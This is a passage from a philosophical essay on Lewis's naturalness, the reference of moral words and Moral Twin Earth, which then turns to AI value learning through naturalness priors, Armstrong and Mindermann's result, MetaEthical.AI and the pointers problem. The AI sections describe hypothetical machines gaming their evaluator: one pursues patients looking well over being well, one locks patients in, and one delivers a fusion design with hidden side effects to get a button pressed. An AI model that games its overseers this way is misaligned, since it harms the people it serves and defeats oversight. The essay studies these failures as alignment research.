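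This seems an acceptable place to leave the problem for beliefs. Weatherson's argument about E-naturalness shows that anyone who thinks we can learn from experience already needs some standard that favours green over grue, and Williams can use the same one. Desires are different, because many philosophers follow David Hume in denying that a basic desire can be contrary to reason, and they can do so without changing what they believe about emeralds. They may find a desire for distant mud bizarre, but they can't use Williams's theory to show that Mary doesn't have it.

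## Whether naturalness can fix the reference of moral words

A person's values are distinct from the reference of that person's word "good". In Lewis's terms, the values belong with the desires in Ao, and the reference belongs with M. Two people can use "good" for the same property and want very different things, just as they can mean the same thing by "dangerous" when only one of them enjoys danger.

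Moral words are a hard case for theories of reference because people who apply them to very different things still seem to be talking about one subject. With most words, a big enough difference in use is a difference in meaning. *Alternative Normative Concepts* (Eklund 2012) points out that a British speaker can call something "chips", an American can deny that it is "chips", and both can be right. But the philosopher R. M. Hare described one culture that thinks it wrong not to fight for one's country and another that thinks it wrong to fight. We think these cultures disagree, not that they mean different things by "wrong".

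### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons turned this observation into an argument. They adapted Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O. Most philosophers accept that the locals' word "water" refers to that liquid, so a visitor from Earth who says "this isn't water" doesn't contradict the locals.

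Horgan and Timmons's first target was Richard Boyd, who held that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose Boyd is right, and the property that regulates our use of "right" has to do with how good an action's consequences are.
2. People on Moral Twin Earth also have a word "right". They normally do what they judge to be "right", and they usually treat it as more important than anything else.
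3. But a different property regulates their use of the word, one that has to do with duties that hold whatever the consequences.
4. On Boyd's theory, their word "right" therefore refers to that other property.
5. So when we call an action "right" and they deny that it is "right", both sides may be correct, as with "water".
6. But we and they seem to disagree about what is right, so Boyd's theory is false.

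They later extended the argument to descriptive theories, including one that Frank Jackson had proposed in 1998. Jackson's theory treats a community's widespread and firmly entrenched moral beliefs the way Lewis treated the detective's story, so that the community's moral words refer to whatever makes those beliefs true. Two communities with different enough beliefs will then refer to different properties. Jackson used an idealized, "mature" version of people's beliefs, but Eklund replies that two communities could refine their beliefs and still end up with different theories, unless "mature" just means "correct".

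Boyd had considered a similar problem from history. Sixteenth-century Europeans talked about the divine right of kings, so perhaps the well-being of kings and aristocrats regulated their use of the word "right". Boyd answered that the well-being of people in general had regulated it all along. That may be true, but Horgan and Timmons's argument requires only a *possible* community in which something else regulates the use of moral words.

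Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable, because it includes an epistemic constraint on reference as well as a causal one. *Moral Kombat* defends analytic naturalism, a family of views that includes Jackson's, and denies that disagreement between communities creates a special problem for it. In one example, Sonya thinks that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong and Kano thinks they aren't, though the two don't seem to disagree about any relevant empirical facts. So disputes of this kind also arise within a single community.

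David Merli questions step 6 because the story doesn't explain how the Twin Earthlings' words came to refer to something different. If we filled in the details, we might no longer feel that they disagree with us. Step 6 seems to be the weakest point in the argument, since only our reaction to the story supports it. Those who share the reaction need a theory on which moral words keep their reference when beliefs and causes vary.

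### A moral magnet

Reference magnetism offers such a theory. Williams explains it in *Normative Reference Magnets* (2018) with two imaginary communities. The citizens of Utilitas blame people for failing to produce as much pleasure as they could. The citizens of Kantopia blame people for acting in ways they could not will as a general law, which violates Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. Williams assumes for the sake of the example that the Kantians are right about what wrongness is.

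Here are some made-up scores for two possible referents of "wrong", with fit and naturalness simply added together:

| Possible referent | Naturalness | Fit in Kantopia | Fit in Utilitas | Total in Kantopia | Total in Utilitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating the categorical imperative | 50 | 90 | 60 | 140 | 110 |
| Failing to maximize pleasure | 10 | 60 | 90 | 70 | 100 |

In both communities, "wrong" refers to violating the categorical imperative. The citizens of Utilitas have many false beliefs about what is wrong, but they are talking about the same thing as the Kantopians and really disagree with them. The word refers to the same property in both communities only because the difference in naturalness (40) is greater than the difference in fit in Utilitas (30). If pleasure's score for naturalness were 25, the word would refer to different properties in the two communities.

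So one moral property has to be *far* more natural than its rivals, and we have no reason to expect that on Lewis's measure. In a base language of fundamental physics, the definitions of pleasure and of being able to will something as a general law would both be very long. If the definition involving pleasure were much shorter, both communities would refer to the failure to maximize pleasure, for reasons unrelated to ethics.

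Mark van Roojen's 2006 version makes a property's eligibility depend on what people are doing. The properties most natural for physics may not be the most natural for biology, and someone engaged in ethics will refer to properties that are natural for ethics. In *Rationalist Metaphysics, Semantics and Metasemantics* (2018), van Roojen describes moral properties as among those that make right actions rational, and holds that this makes them fit for moral words to refer to. Laura and François Schroeter object to the 2006 version that whether someone is engaged in ethics seems to depend on what they are thinking about. If so, using it to explain what they are thinking about would be circular.

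Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) instead give up the idea that naturalness depends on distance from physics. They count the basic properties of any serious science as perfectly natural, and they count moral theory as a serious science. Williams had considered the same repair for biology and geology. Moral permissibility is then as natural as mass or charge. They must assume that ethics has basic properties of its own and that the properties people might confuse with permissibility are much less natural. For readers who want less metaphysics, they also offer a debunking account, which explains why moral words *seem* to have such stable reference.

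### The egoists

Relaxing the standard for naturalness also admits rival candidates for what moral words refer to. The Schroeters had already warned that if conventional morality, the satisfaction of preferences and human flourishing are all joints in nature, then naturalness won't determine which of them moral words refer to. Dunaway and McPherson can reply that not all of these belong to a serious science, but Williams argues that one rival is enough to raise the problem.

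He imagines a community of egoists, who blame people for failing to maximize their own self-interest. Self-interest plausibly has a basic role in economics, in psychology, or in the part of ethics that deals with prudence, so it should be perfectly natural too. On the same made-up scale, the scores for the egoists' word "wrong" might be:

| Possible referent | Naturalness | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
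| Violating the categorical imperative | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Failing to maximize one's own self-interest | 50 | 90 | 140 |

When the candidate properties are equally natural, reference depends on fit, so the egoists' moral words refer to self-interest. The egoists then no longer disagree with the Kantopians, which is the result magnetism was supposed to prevent. Williams calls this "a structural defect, not a puncture to be patched." On any account of naturalness, if another property of actions is as natural as wrongness, there could be people who mistake it for wrongness.

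Dunaway and McPherson could try to find a standard that admits wrongness and excludes every such property, but it is hard to see how they could defend one without simply declaring that moral properties are special. The objection does not work, however, against someone who accepts that the egoists are talking about self-interest.

Williams also treats the egoists as a counterexample to the whole theory that trades eligibility against fit. He calls that theory "folklore" and, like Schwarz and Weatherson, doesn't attribute it to Lewis.

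### More natural is not always better

Even if naturalness gave every community the same referent for "good", it might not give anyone a reason to care about that referent. Sider once suggested that people who argue about whether beauty is objective should ask whether some aesthetic words are more natural than all their possible rivals. Eklund replies with an example in which two communities apply "tasty" to different things. Everything that one community enjoys contains a certain chemical, while nothing so simple unites what the other enjoys. The first community's word stands for a more natural property, but that doesn't mean its members have better taste.

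Reference magnetism would have an even stranger consequence if the chemical made the property natural enough to override use. "Tasty" would then refer to that property in both communities, and the second community would be wrong about what is tasty whenever it enjoyed food without the chemical. A magnetist could say that "tasty" doesn't work like "wrong", but would then need something besides naturalness to explain the difference.

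Eklund's main argument is about words like "ought", when we use them to say what to do, all things considered. He imagines a community with a word, "ought\*", that guides their actions exactly as "ought" guides ours but applies to different actions. They are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We protest that they ought not to do it. They agree, but answer that they ought\* to. We say that what they ought\* to do isn't what they really ought to do. They agree again, and add that what they ought to do isn't what they really ought\* to do. Everything both sides say is true, yet the community still seems to be missing something.

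Dasgupta raised a similar problem with "shmought", which Sider answered by appealing to naturalness. That answer doesn't work if "ought\*" is just as natural as "ought".

Eklund presents a dilemma. If such a community is impossible, then any theory that allows it is false, including Boyd's and Jackson's. If it is possible, we have to choose between two uncomfortable views:

- There is a further question about which word should guide action, but nobody can state it. If we use "ought" to ask it, the answer is trivially in our favour, and if they use "ought\*", it is trivially in theirs.
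- There is no further question. But then it is hard to see why what we ought to do should matter more, objectively, than what we ought\* to do.

Reference magnetism seems to face this dilemma. On this theory, when possible referents are equally natural, how a community uses a word determines which one it refers to. Two communities could therefore have words that guide action in the same way but refer to different things, as with the egoists.

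*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a reply to Timothy Williamson, describes a version of the problem that a single person could face. Someone who visited Moral Twin Earth might learn both what is right in our sense and what is right in its inhabitants' sense. The visitor would then have to decide which of the two to consult about what to do, and knowing exactly what each word refers to wouldn't help with that decision.

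### Reference from the role of a concept

The egoists and the Kantopians use "wrong" to do the same job, since both blame people for what they judge to be wrong. Perhaps this job, rather than naturalness, fixes the word's reference. Eklund's example of such a theory is Ralph Wedgwood's. Wedgwood considers a concept whose only rule is that anyone who accepts that it applies to two options is committed to preferring the first to the second. He takes the concept to refer to whatever relation between the options makes that preference correct. Any two communities whose concepts follow this rule then refer to the same relation, if there is one. There may be none, because a preference is correct only if it accords with the goal of practical reasoning, and practical reasoning may not have one.

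Williams reaches a similar conclusion from his own version of radical interpretation. He imagines Sally, who has a concept W, and asks what W refers to. Sally blames people for actions she judges to be W and without excuse, and doesn't blame them for actions she judges not to be W. She judges that Harry's cheating in an exam was W and that his tactical voting wasn't.

1. On Williams's theory, the correct interpretation makes Sally as responsive to reasons as possible.
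2. Assume that, to do this, it must make the link between W and blame as reasonable as possible.
3. It is reasonable to blame Harry directly for doing something wrong without an excuse. It isn't reasonable to blame him directly because his action had a feature that an action could have without being wrong. If the Kantians are right, failing to maximize pleasure is such a feature, so W doesn't refer to it.
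4. W might still refer to something narrower than wrongness, such as deceiving people out of self-interest. But then it would make no sense for Sally to stop short of blaming Harry just because his voting wasn't W, since it could have been wrong in some other way.
5. W therefore refers to wrongness.

Williams uses blame only as an example. He thinks a role in deliberation, such as making Sally prefer not to do what she judges to be W, would support the same argument with changes to steps 3 and 4.

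The conclusion holds even if Sally is a convinced utilitarian. She judges that Harry's cheating failed to maximize pleasure, infers that it was wrong, and blames him because it was wrong. If W referred to the failure to maximize pleasure, more of her beliefs would be true, but it would no longer be reasonable for her to blame people directly for acts that are W. Williams's theory favors interpretations that make people reasonable over those that make more of their beliefs true, as Lewis's improved version of charity did in the case of Karl and the stopped clock.

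Step 2 can fail. Williams describes Suzy, who doesn't reason her way to utilitarianism but has a basic, unshakeable disposition to call an action W whenever it fails to maximize pleasure. If W refers to wrongness, this disposition is unreasonable, and if W refers to the failure to maximize pleasure, her blaming is unreasonable. Williams accepts that her concept doesn't determinately refer to wrongness. Sarpek, a Klingon who prizes honour and blames people for acts of mercy, is a harder case. Williams thinks that if Sarpek's upbringing made his moral beliefs reasonable, his concept refers to wrongness, as Sally's does. If the beliefs are unreasonable, he may be more like Suzy.

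Naturalness still helps fix reference in this theory, but its role is smaller. Because it is more reasonable to generalize about green than about grue, natural properties may attract the concepts we use to generalize. They don't attract all concepts, since if someone has a concept of grue and refuses to generalize with it, interpreting it as a concept of green would make the refusal unreasonable. This kind of attraction also doesn't help fix the reference of "wrong", because we can generalize equally well about violating the categorical imperative, failing to maximize pleasure and failing to maximize self-interest.

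The argument relies on moral premises, which limits what it can show. If the utilitarians were right about wrongness, the same steps would show that W refers to the failure to maximize pleasure in both Kantopia and Utilitas. So the theory may explain why the two communities are talking about the same thing, but it can't establish which of them is right. In *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo examine an argument from a theory of moral reference to conclusions about what is right, and find that it can't justify those conclusions.

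Williams also assumes that moral reasons apply to people regardless of what they want. Boyd and Peter Railton think such reasons depend on people's aims. If they are right, the argument works only for people who share the relevant aim, so what someone's word "wrong" refers to depends partly on what they want.

### What Sally wants

If Williams is right, and the Kantians are right about ethics, Sally's word "wrong" refers to violating the categorical imperative. She may still want the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, and be willing to kill one innocent person to save many. We could not work out these desires from what her word refers to, because a Kantopian's word refers to the same thing. We would have to work them out from her behaviour and her evidence, using rationalization and charity, as we would if she had no moral words.

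The two questions are connected if Sally wants to do what is right, *whatever that turns out to be*. Suppose she must choose whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and is 80% confident that the sacrifice is right and 20% confident that refusing is. If she cares only about doing the right thing, and gives that a utility of 10, the sacrifice has an expected utility of 8 and refusing has 2. If a Kantian friend lowers her confidence in the sacrifice to 30%, these become 3 and 7, and she should refuse. But if she cares instead about how many people survive, the conversation shouldn't change her choice.

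Lewis's possible worlds do not describe this uncertainty well. If the sacrifice is wrong because of what wrongness is, then a sacrifice in exactly those circumstances is wrong in every possible world. Sally cannot give 30% of her credence to worlds where it is right, because there are none. But the difference in what she would do is still a real difference in her values. A neighbour or a machine that had learned only what her word "wrong" refers to could not predict what she would do after talking to her friend.

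## Whether a naturalness prior could pick out human values for a learner

A machine that acts on people's behalf has to learn what they value, but however much it observes, many hypotheses about their values will fit the evidence. Lewis's preference for natural contents suggests a way to choose between them. The machine could start by assigning higher probability to hypotheses on which people value fairly natural things, and favor other hypotheses only if the evidence for them is strong enough.

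A naturalness prior makes this precise. We write each hypothesis about people's values in some base language, code it as a string of 0s and 1s, and let L(h) be the length in bits of the shortest definition of hypothesis h. After seeing data D, the learner's credence in h is proportional to

2^(−L(h)) × P(D | h).

The first factor is the prior. Each extra bit in the definition halves it, so it equals the chance of producing the definition by tossing a coin for each bit. No definition may begin with another complete definition, since otherwise the priors could add up to more than 1. The second factor is the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if h were true.

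### From a condition on values to a starting bias

For Lewis, once we have found the interpretation of Karl that does best on naturalness and the other criteria, there is no further fact for it to get wrong. A learner's prior, however, is a guess about what people are like, and it may be wrong.

If Lewis is right, the learner has some reason to guess that people's values are natural, because people can't have mostly gruesome values. But this supports the learner's conclusions only if the learner also has everything else Lewis gave his interpreter, including the privileged base language and the facts about what Karl would do on any evidence. The most natural hypothesis that fits a small sample of Karl's behaviour may be wrong about his values.

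Lewis was concerned with the biases and values we ascribe to Karl, whereas a naturalness prior is a bias of the machine itself. A machine could predict that unseen emeralds will be green, and so share the bias that Lewis ascribes to Karl, without assuming anything about whether people want natural things.

The formula also puts a price on naturalness, which Lewis left vague. For the learner, the best hypothesis is the one with the lowest value of

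L(h) + log₂(1 / P(D | h)),

so an extra bit of definition counts exactly as much as halving the likelihood. When two interpretations of Karl tie, Lewis would say that there may be no fact about which is right. The learner gives each of them the same credence, as though there were a fact that it hadn't discovered.

### Being well and looking well

Imagine a machine that helps to run a hospital. An evaluator looks at the patients after the machine has treated them and labels each result good or bad. The machine considers three hypotheses about what people value, with made-up lengths:

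| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Prior odds against "people are well" |
|---|---|---|
| People are well | 10 | – |
| People look well to the evaluator | 8 | 4 to 1 in its favour |
| People are well until 2100 and ill from then on | 30 | About a million to 1 against it |

The hypothesis about 2100 works like "grue". No label the evaluator gives before then can distinguish it from "people are well", so the choice depends entirely on the prior. The difference of 20 bits makes the odds 2^20 to 1 against the gerrymandered hypothesis, so the learner can safely ignore it. Lewis wanted natural properties for cases like this.

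The prior does badly with "people look well to the evaluator". Looking well is not a gerrymandered property, and its definition in this base language is two bits shorter than the definition of being well, so the learner starts out favouring the wrong hypothesis by 4 to 1.

To allow for labelling mistakes, suppose that a label has a probability of 0.98 under a hypothesis it agrees with and 0.02 under one it doesn't. Most labels make no difference to the odds, because most patients who look well are well. But a few who look well have an illness that the evaluator can't see, and she labels their treatment good. Such a label has a probability of 0.98 if people value looking well and 0.02 if they value being well, so it multiplies the odds in favour of "look well" by 0.98 / 0.02, or 49.

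The problem might be the choice of base language. In a different one, "people look well to the evaluator" might take 14 bits, because it has to mention an evaluator and how things seem to her. "People are well" would then have prior odds of 16 to 1 over it.

| Mistaken labels | Odds for "look well" if it takes 8 bits | Odds for "look well" if it takes 14 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 16 |
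| 1 | 196 to 1 | About 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 9,604 to 1 | About 150 to 1 |

A single mistaken label is enough to put the rival hypothesis ahead. Each mistake favors the rival by log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits, so "people are well" would have to be at least 57 bits shorter to stay ahead after ten of them. Collecting more labels of the same kind adds to the rival's advantage, because the evaluator's mistakes are systematic and occur exactly where the two hypotheses disagree.

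Better labels would help. If a blood test reveals the illness and the evaluator changes her label to "bad", the odds move by a factor of 49 in the other direction. But the hypothesis "people look well to the evaluator after a blood test" also agrees with all the corrected labels, and the same problem arises for anything the test misses.

### How much there is to learn

Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* argues that most of the categories people care about are not natural ones. A system whose only goal is prediction could describe the boundary of a natural category briefly, but the boundary of a value-laden category depends on human values, which take a great deal of information to specify. A definition of people being well, for example, would take far more than ten bits. On this argument, value-laden categories seem simple to us only because of the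 way we already process them.

A commenter on the same page replies that this just means the learner needs more data. The example partly supports this reply. Each correct label on which two hypotheses disagree favors the one that predicts it by 5.6 bits, so about 180 such labels would offset a definition 1,000 bits longer than its rival's.

However, the data have to include such cases. Arbital considers a learner that needs to know about 18 important things when only 17 of them vary between the good examples and the bad ones. Suppose the missing one is that patients are free to leave, which was true of everyone the evaluator saw. A definition of people's values that omits it will fit all the labels. If mentioning it takes 10 bits, the shorter definition starts out favoured 1,024 to 1, and no label changes those odds. So the same prior that counts against grue-like values also leads the learner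 to omit a real one. A machine that then searched for the treatment with the highest score might choose one that involves locking patients in.

### Values and mistakes

A learner could allow for mistaken labels by using hypotheses with two parts, one about what people value and the other about how the evaluator labels things. Two such hypotheses predict her labels perfectly: "people value being well, and the evaluator goes by how they look" and "people value looking well, and the evaluator is accurate". The first has to define both being well and looking well, which takes 18 bits, while the second takes only 8 if we count no bits for the evaluator's accuracy. The prior therefore favours the second hypothesis, which is wrong, by 1,024 to 1.

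More labels won't help, because both accounts predict the same ones. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that the relative probability of two theories never changes if they always make the same predictions. This is harmless in science, where we can use either theory to make predictions, but it matters here because a machine whose goal is for people to look well will treat them differently from one whose goal is for them to be well.

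Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general the problem is. They suppose that a learner already knows what someone would do in every situation. The learner has to divide this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which represents how she gets from her wants to her actions, mistakes included. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Preferring the account with the shortest program doesn't solve the problem, because some of the shortest accounts are absurd. On one of them she wants nothing and would act the same whatever she wanted, and on another she wants only to do exactly what she does. These accounts add little to a description of her behaviour, which every account has to include in some form. Any reasonable account also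 has a counterpart of about the same length, on which she has the opposite values and always acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove, that the reasonable account is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

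Naturalness might do better than general simplicity, because we can apply it to the values alone instead of to the whole account. Here are four interpretations of Ruth, who spends her days nursing the sick:

| What Ruth wants | How she acts | Length of the value | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to be well | She does roughly what serves this best | 10 bits | Nothing |
| People not to be well | She does roughly what serves this worst | 11 bits | Rationalization |
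| Nothing | She would act the same whatever she wanted | 1 bit | Charity |
| To do exactly what she does | She does it | Millions of bits | Naturalness and charity |

The naturalness prior easily excludes the wish to do exactly what she does, since defining that wish requires a complete description of her behaviour. But it hardly counts against the reversed value, which is only one negation longer, so the odds against it are only 2 to 1. In a language with a short word for "ill", the prior might even favour the reversed value.

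Rationalization excludes the reversed value, because on Lewis's account a state that regularly leads Ruth to make people well can't be a desire for them to be ill. But it allows the interpretation on which she wants nothing, since all her options then tie for the highest expected utility. The naturalness prior favours this interpretation, because no value is shorter. Only charity counts against it, since we don't think that someone living Ruth's life would be indifferent to everything.

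A naturalness prior helps a learner distinguish some biases from values. Suppose someone will pay more for chocolate after thinking about a large number. She may like chocolate and misjudge its price, or she may really want *chocolate after large numbers* more than other chocolate. The second value is unnatural, like the desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, so the prior will count against it.

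But if the learner penalizes complicated values and not complicated mistakes, it will attribute mistakes to people wherever doing so makes their values simpler. Some people like a window seat on trains and an aisle seat on planes. Their values would be simpler if they always preferred window seats and chose aisle seats on planes by mistake. A learner that adopted this interpretation would book them window seats on planes and treat this as correcting an error. If we also penalize complicated mistakes to prevent this, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns.

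They acknowledge that an account's length depends on the language it is written in, and that in some contrived languages the reasonable account would be the shortest. Lewis's privileged base language would stop us from choosing one of these just to get the answer we want, but it gives us no reason to expect that the reasonable account is short.

### Looking inside the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann give their learner only behavioural data. If Ruth's brain contains one mechanism that represents what she wants and another that chooses actions, the shortest program for her behaviour may have the same two parts, and the reasonable account may be among the shortest after all. The learner would have to examine her brain to find out whether it contains these two mechanisms. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar difference between Davidson, whose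 interpreter has only the behavioural facts, and Lewis, whose interpreter has all the physical facts.

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, designed a procedure that uses the physical facts. It is called MetaEthical.AI, and she describes it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. This is close to what Lewis assumed about Karl. The procedure has roughly five steps:

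1. Find ways of translating the states of a brain into the states of a decision algorithm, which has credences and preferences. A translation has to respect what causes what. If we let the brain run for a moment and then translate its state, we must get the same result as if we had translated first and then run the algorithm.
2. Choose the translation that does best on several standards. It should compress the description of how the brain works, explain as much of the brain as possible, and make the person's credences coherent and her choices good means to her ends.
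3. Assign contents. The simplest states refer to the person's own sensory states, and others refer to things by logical and causal descriptions, such as "the cause of this and that sensory state".
4. Work out what the person would value if she decided what to value more successfully by her own standards. To do this, simulate all the ways she might go on from here, and give more weight to those in which her values change for reasons she accepts.
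5. Restate everyone's resulting values in terms of things in the world, and use a social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's preferences, to reach a compromise.

Much of this procedure resembles Lewis's account. The standards in step 2 include a version of rationalization, and the descriptions in step 3 work like his causal descriptivism. The procedure also makes progress with Ruth. If her brain contains states that vary with her aims and guide what she does, then an interpretation on which she wants nothing leaves those states unexplained. The reversed interpretation is harder to rule out. We could change the sign of all her preferences and have the algorithm choose whatever she prefers least, and the translation would still preserve the causal relations and compress nearly as well. Only the requirement in step 2 that she choose good means to her ends rules it out.

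Naturalness has no direct role in MetaEthical.AI. Compression favours short descriptions of how the brain works, not natural objects for it to think about. But the procedure needs a list of the variables that make up the world to start, and Ku said in answer to a question that her first version takes this list as given. So the choice of base language, which Lewis thought nature had settled, is part of the input.

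This choice affects the result, as a commenter on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* pointed out. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and Bob prefers coffee to tea. If we treat coffee in a red cup and coffee in a blue cup as different outcomes, Ann and Bob disagree about two pairs instead of one, even though neither cares about cups. A social welfare function that measures how far apart people's rankings are may then select a different compromise. The commenter also asked how a ranking alone could settle the choice between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that it couldn't and said the rankings would have to include lotteries.

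Another commenter questioned step 4, which depends on telling genuine changes in a person's values from distortions: "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change in value that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own standards for what to value. If Karl comes to love raw eel because he decided to be more adventurous, the change is genuine, but if he loves it only because it reminds him of a happy summer, it is a distortion, and the procedure gives that version of his future less weight. This answer is clear, but it relies heavily on Karl's standards. If he has no view about how people should acquire their tastes, the procedure has little basis for telling genuine changes from distortions.

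Nobody could run MetaEthical.AI. Step 2 requires the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no computer can calculate in general. Ku suggests using an approximation and thinks the remaining steps are computable in principle, though they would take an astronomical amount of time. She had written automated tests for about 42% of the code's procedures, mostly the easier ones, because ordinary computers can't do much with code meant for an infinitely powerful one. A sympathetic reader asked how many scientific breakthroughs it would take before anyone could carry out an instruction like "map each brain to its rational self's values". The procedure could still correctly describe what a learner should try to approximate, which is how Ku thinks of it.

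### The pointers problem

Step 5 restates people's values in terms of things in the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that we don't know how to do this, even for a perfectly rational person, and he considers it the main conceptual obstacle to building AI that does what people want.

The hospital's problem also arises on a larger scale. He imagines a machine that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In some of them a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but most of the pictures don't show it. He would rank all of these worlds low if he knew, but he does so only when the pictures include news broadcasts showing mass graves. The machine concludes that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

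According to Wentworth, the machine goes wrong because people mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger's smile is sincere. Statisticians call these latent variables. We act on our estimates of them, but we want the things themselves to be good. The person the machine watches can't affect some of them, such as the happiness of people he will never meet, just as Mary can't affect the mud in distant galaxies, so the machine can't learn from his choices how he values them.

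If the machine instead described the actions it might take and asked him to rank those, he would have to predict their effects, and he might lack the concepts to understand some of the actions. People who had never heard of genes couldn't have ranked a proposal for genetic engineering.

The hardest case is someone whose picture of the world is wrong. Suppose she wants ghosts to be happy. The machine will make bad predictions if it adopts her picture, but its own picture contains no ghosts, so her value would have nothing to apply to.

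Lewis's possible worlds solve part of this puzzle. The proposition that ghosts are happy is a set of worlds, and she can want our world to belong to that set even though it doesn't. But the machine still has to determine, from a description of a world in its own terms, whether people are well there. A naturalness prior can't do this, because it ranks definitions in the machine's language by length, and we can't measure the length of the definition of "people are well" until we know which expression in that language has that meaning.

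Naturalness might help with the search. Wentworth thinks at least some of our concepts correspond to patterns that any intelligent creature would have reason to notice. Trees are an example, because we can learn about other trees by examining one. He expects we can usually find the correspondence for concepts like this, though not for ghosts. We would need experiments to find out whether trained models share our concepts.

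Several readers proposed other solutions. One thinks the machine should learn a person's beliefs along with her values, and act on both. If the machine believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't trust that belief, she won't want it to carry out plans that depend on it, even if the machine has her values exactly right. Since people's actual beliefs are often irrational, this reader would use the ones they endorse on reflection. But someone who believes in ghosts might still endorse that belief on reflection.

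Another reader suggests treating the person as someone who is still learning. She has a loose picture of the world that many detailed hypotheses could fill in. Each hypothesis includes a rule for translating its details back into the loose picture's terms. Her values apply to the loose picture, so they survive when she changes her mind about the details. This explains how people could go on caring about each other after learning that they are made of atoms. It works less well for values about ghosts, unless her loose picture already allows for a world without ghosts.

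A third reader objects that a highly intelligent machine will understand English, so we can just tell it what we mean. Wentworth replies that it also has to act on what we mean. Suppose its training has rewarded it for getting him to press a button, and he promises to press the button in return for the design of a fusion generator. The machine may know exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pressed the button. To train it differently, its designers would need to know which of its internal variables represent what he wants. The reader regards this as a separate problem about motivation. Either way, understanding the word "well" doesn't determine which hypothesis about being well the machine acts on.

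### Charity without a human interpreter

Lewis's principle of charity appeals to what *we* would find reasonable. He could rely on this because his readers were human, and already found it reasonable to want soup and strange to want a saucer of mud. A machine that used its own standards of reasonableness might misinterpret people badly. One that cared only about chess would interpret Karl's trips to the kitchen as his way of keeping up his strength for the game. Its designers have to give it human standards, or it has to learn them.

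Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people do share some standards. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Since behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone wants, people must be relying on shared assumptions that they didn't learn just by observing each other. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a learner with a few of them could work out the rest from data.

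They also give evidence that the agreement is limited. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choices in a well-known decision problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their own values.

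The machine can't learn human standards just by asking people which desires are reasonable. Their answers are labels like any others, so the machine would still have to distinguish "reasonable" from "seems reasonable to the person answering", just as it has to distinguish being well from looking well. Each mistaken answer shifts the odds towards "seems reasonable". Asking people whether their answers were accurate only produces more labels with the same problem. So the designers have to provide at least some of the charity themselves.

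A small penalty can reverse the odds. When the hospital's machine allowed for mistakes, the odds were 1,024 to 1 in favour of "people value looking well, and the evaluator is accurate". Suppose its designers add 20 bits to the length of any hypothesis on which people care only about how things look to an evaluator. That hypothesis is now 28 bits long and the correct one is 18, so the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of the correct one. The designers based this penalty on their knowledge that patients want to recover, and not just to look as if they have, rather than on any measurement of definitions.

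The designers would need to make a similar judgment about other rivals, such as "people feel well". A patient with an incurable illness feels well if a drug keeps him cheerful. People disagree about how much that matters if he is still ill, so the designers may have no shared human judgment to give the machine.

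## Whether trained models share the concepts human values are about

The hospital's machine needs some internal expression that stands for people being well, and so far we have supposed that its designers write one in a base language. But nobody chooses the internal language of a modern AI system. A neural network develops its own representations as it learns to predict text or recognize pictures, and researchers have to find out afterwards what they represent. If networks tend to develop the concepts people use, the designers' task is much easier.

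According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, trained models will share the concepts human values are about. Wentworth, who proposed it, expects many kinds of learner, human and machine, to settle on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what helps to predict other things. A gear contains an immense number of atoms, but anyone who wants to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, human or not, has reason to ignore them and track how far the gear has turned.

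### Naturalness with and without learners

Whether a property is natural in Lewis's sense doesn't depend on any learner. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a prediction about what learners will do, and it could be false even if Lewis was right.

The two ideas also favour different properties. Quark colour may be perfectly natural, but a learner that sees only photographs of kitchens has no use for it. The same learner will soon have something like a concept of a kettle, even though a definition of "kettle" in terms of physics would be enormously long.

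*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* explicitly makes naturalness depend on learners. It counts a concept as more natural the more strongly it is favoured by algorithms that can learn efficiently about our universe. On this definition, a concept's naturalness can't explain why learners converge on it, because being natural just means being favoured by those learners. Lewis would have found that unsatisfying, but a designer might not mind, since she only needs the machine to have the concept.

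### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when two learners must have matching concepts. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observable things but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that knowing the value of his would be enough to work out the value of hers.

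One of their examples is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a sealed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate regions of the gas, including the position and velocity of every molecule. The temperature, T, meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the temperature, learning about one region tells us nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | T) = P(X₁ | T) × P(X₂ | T).
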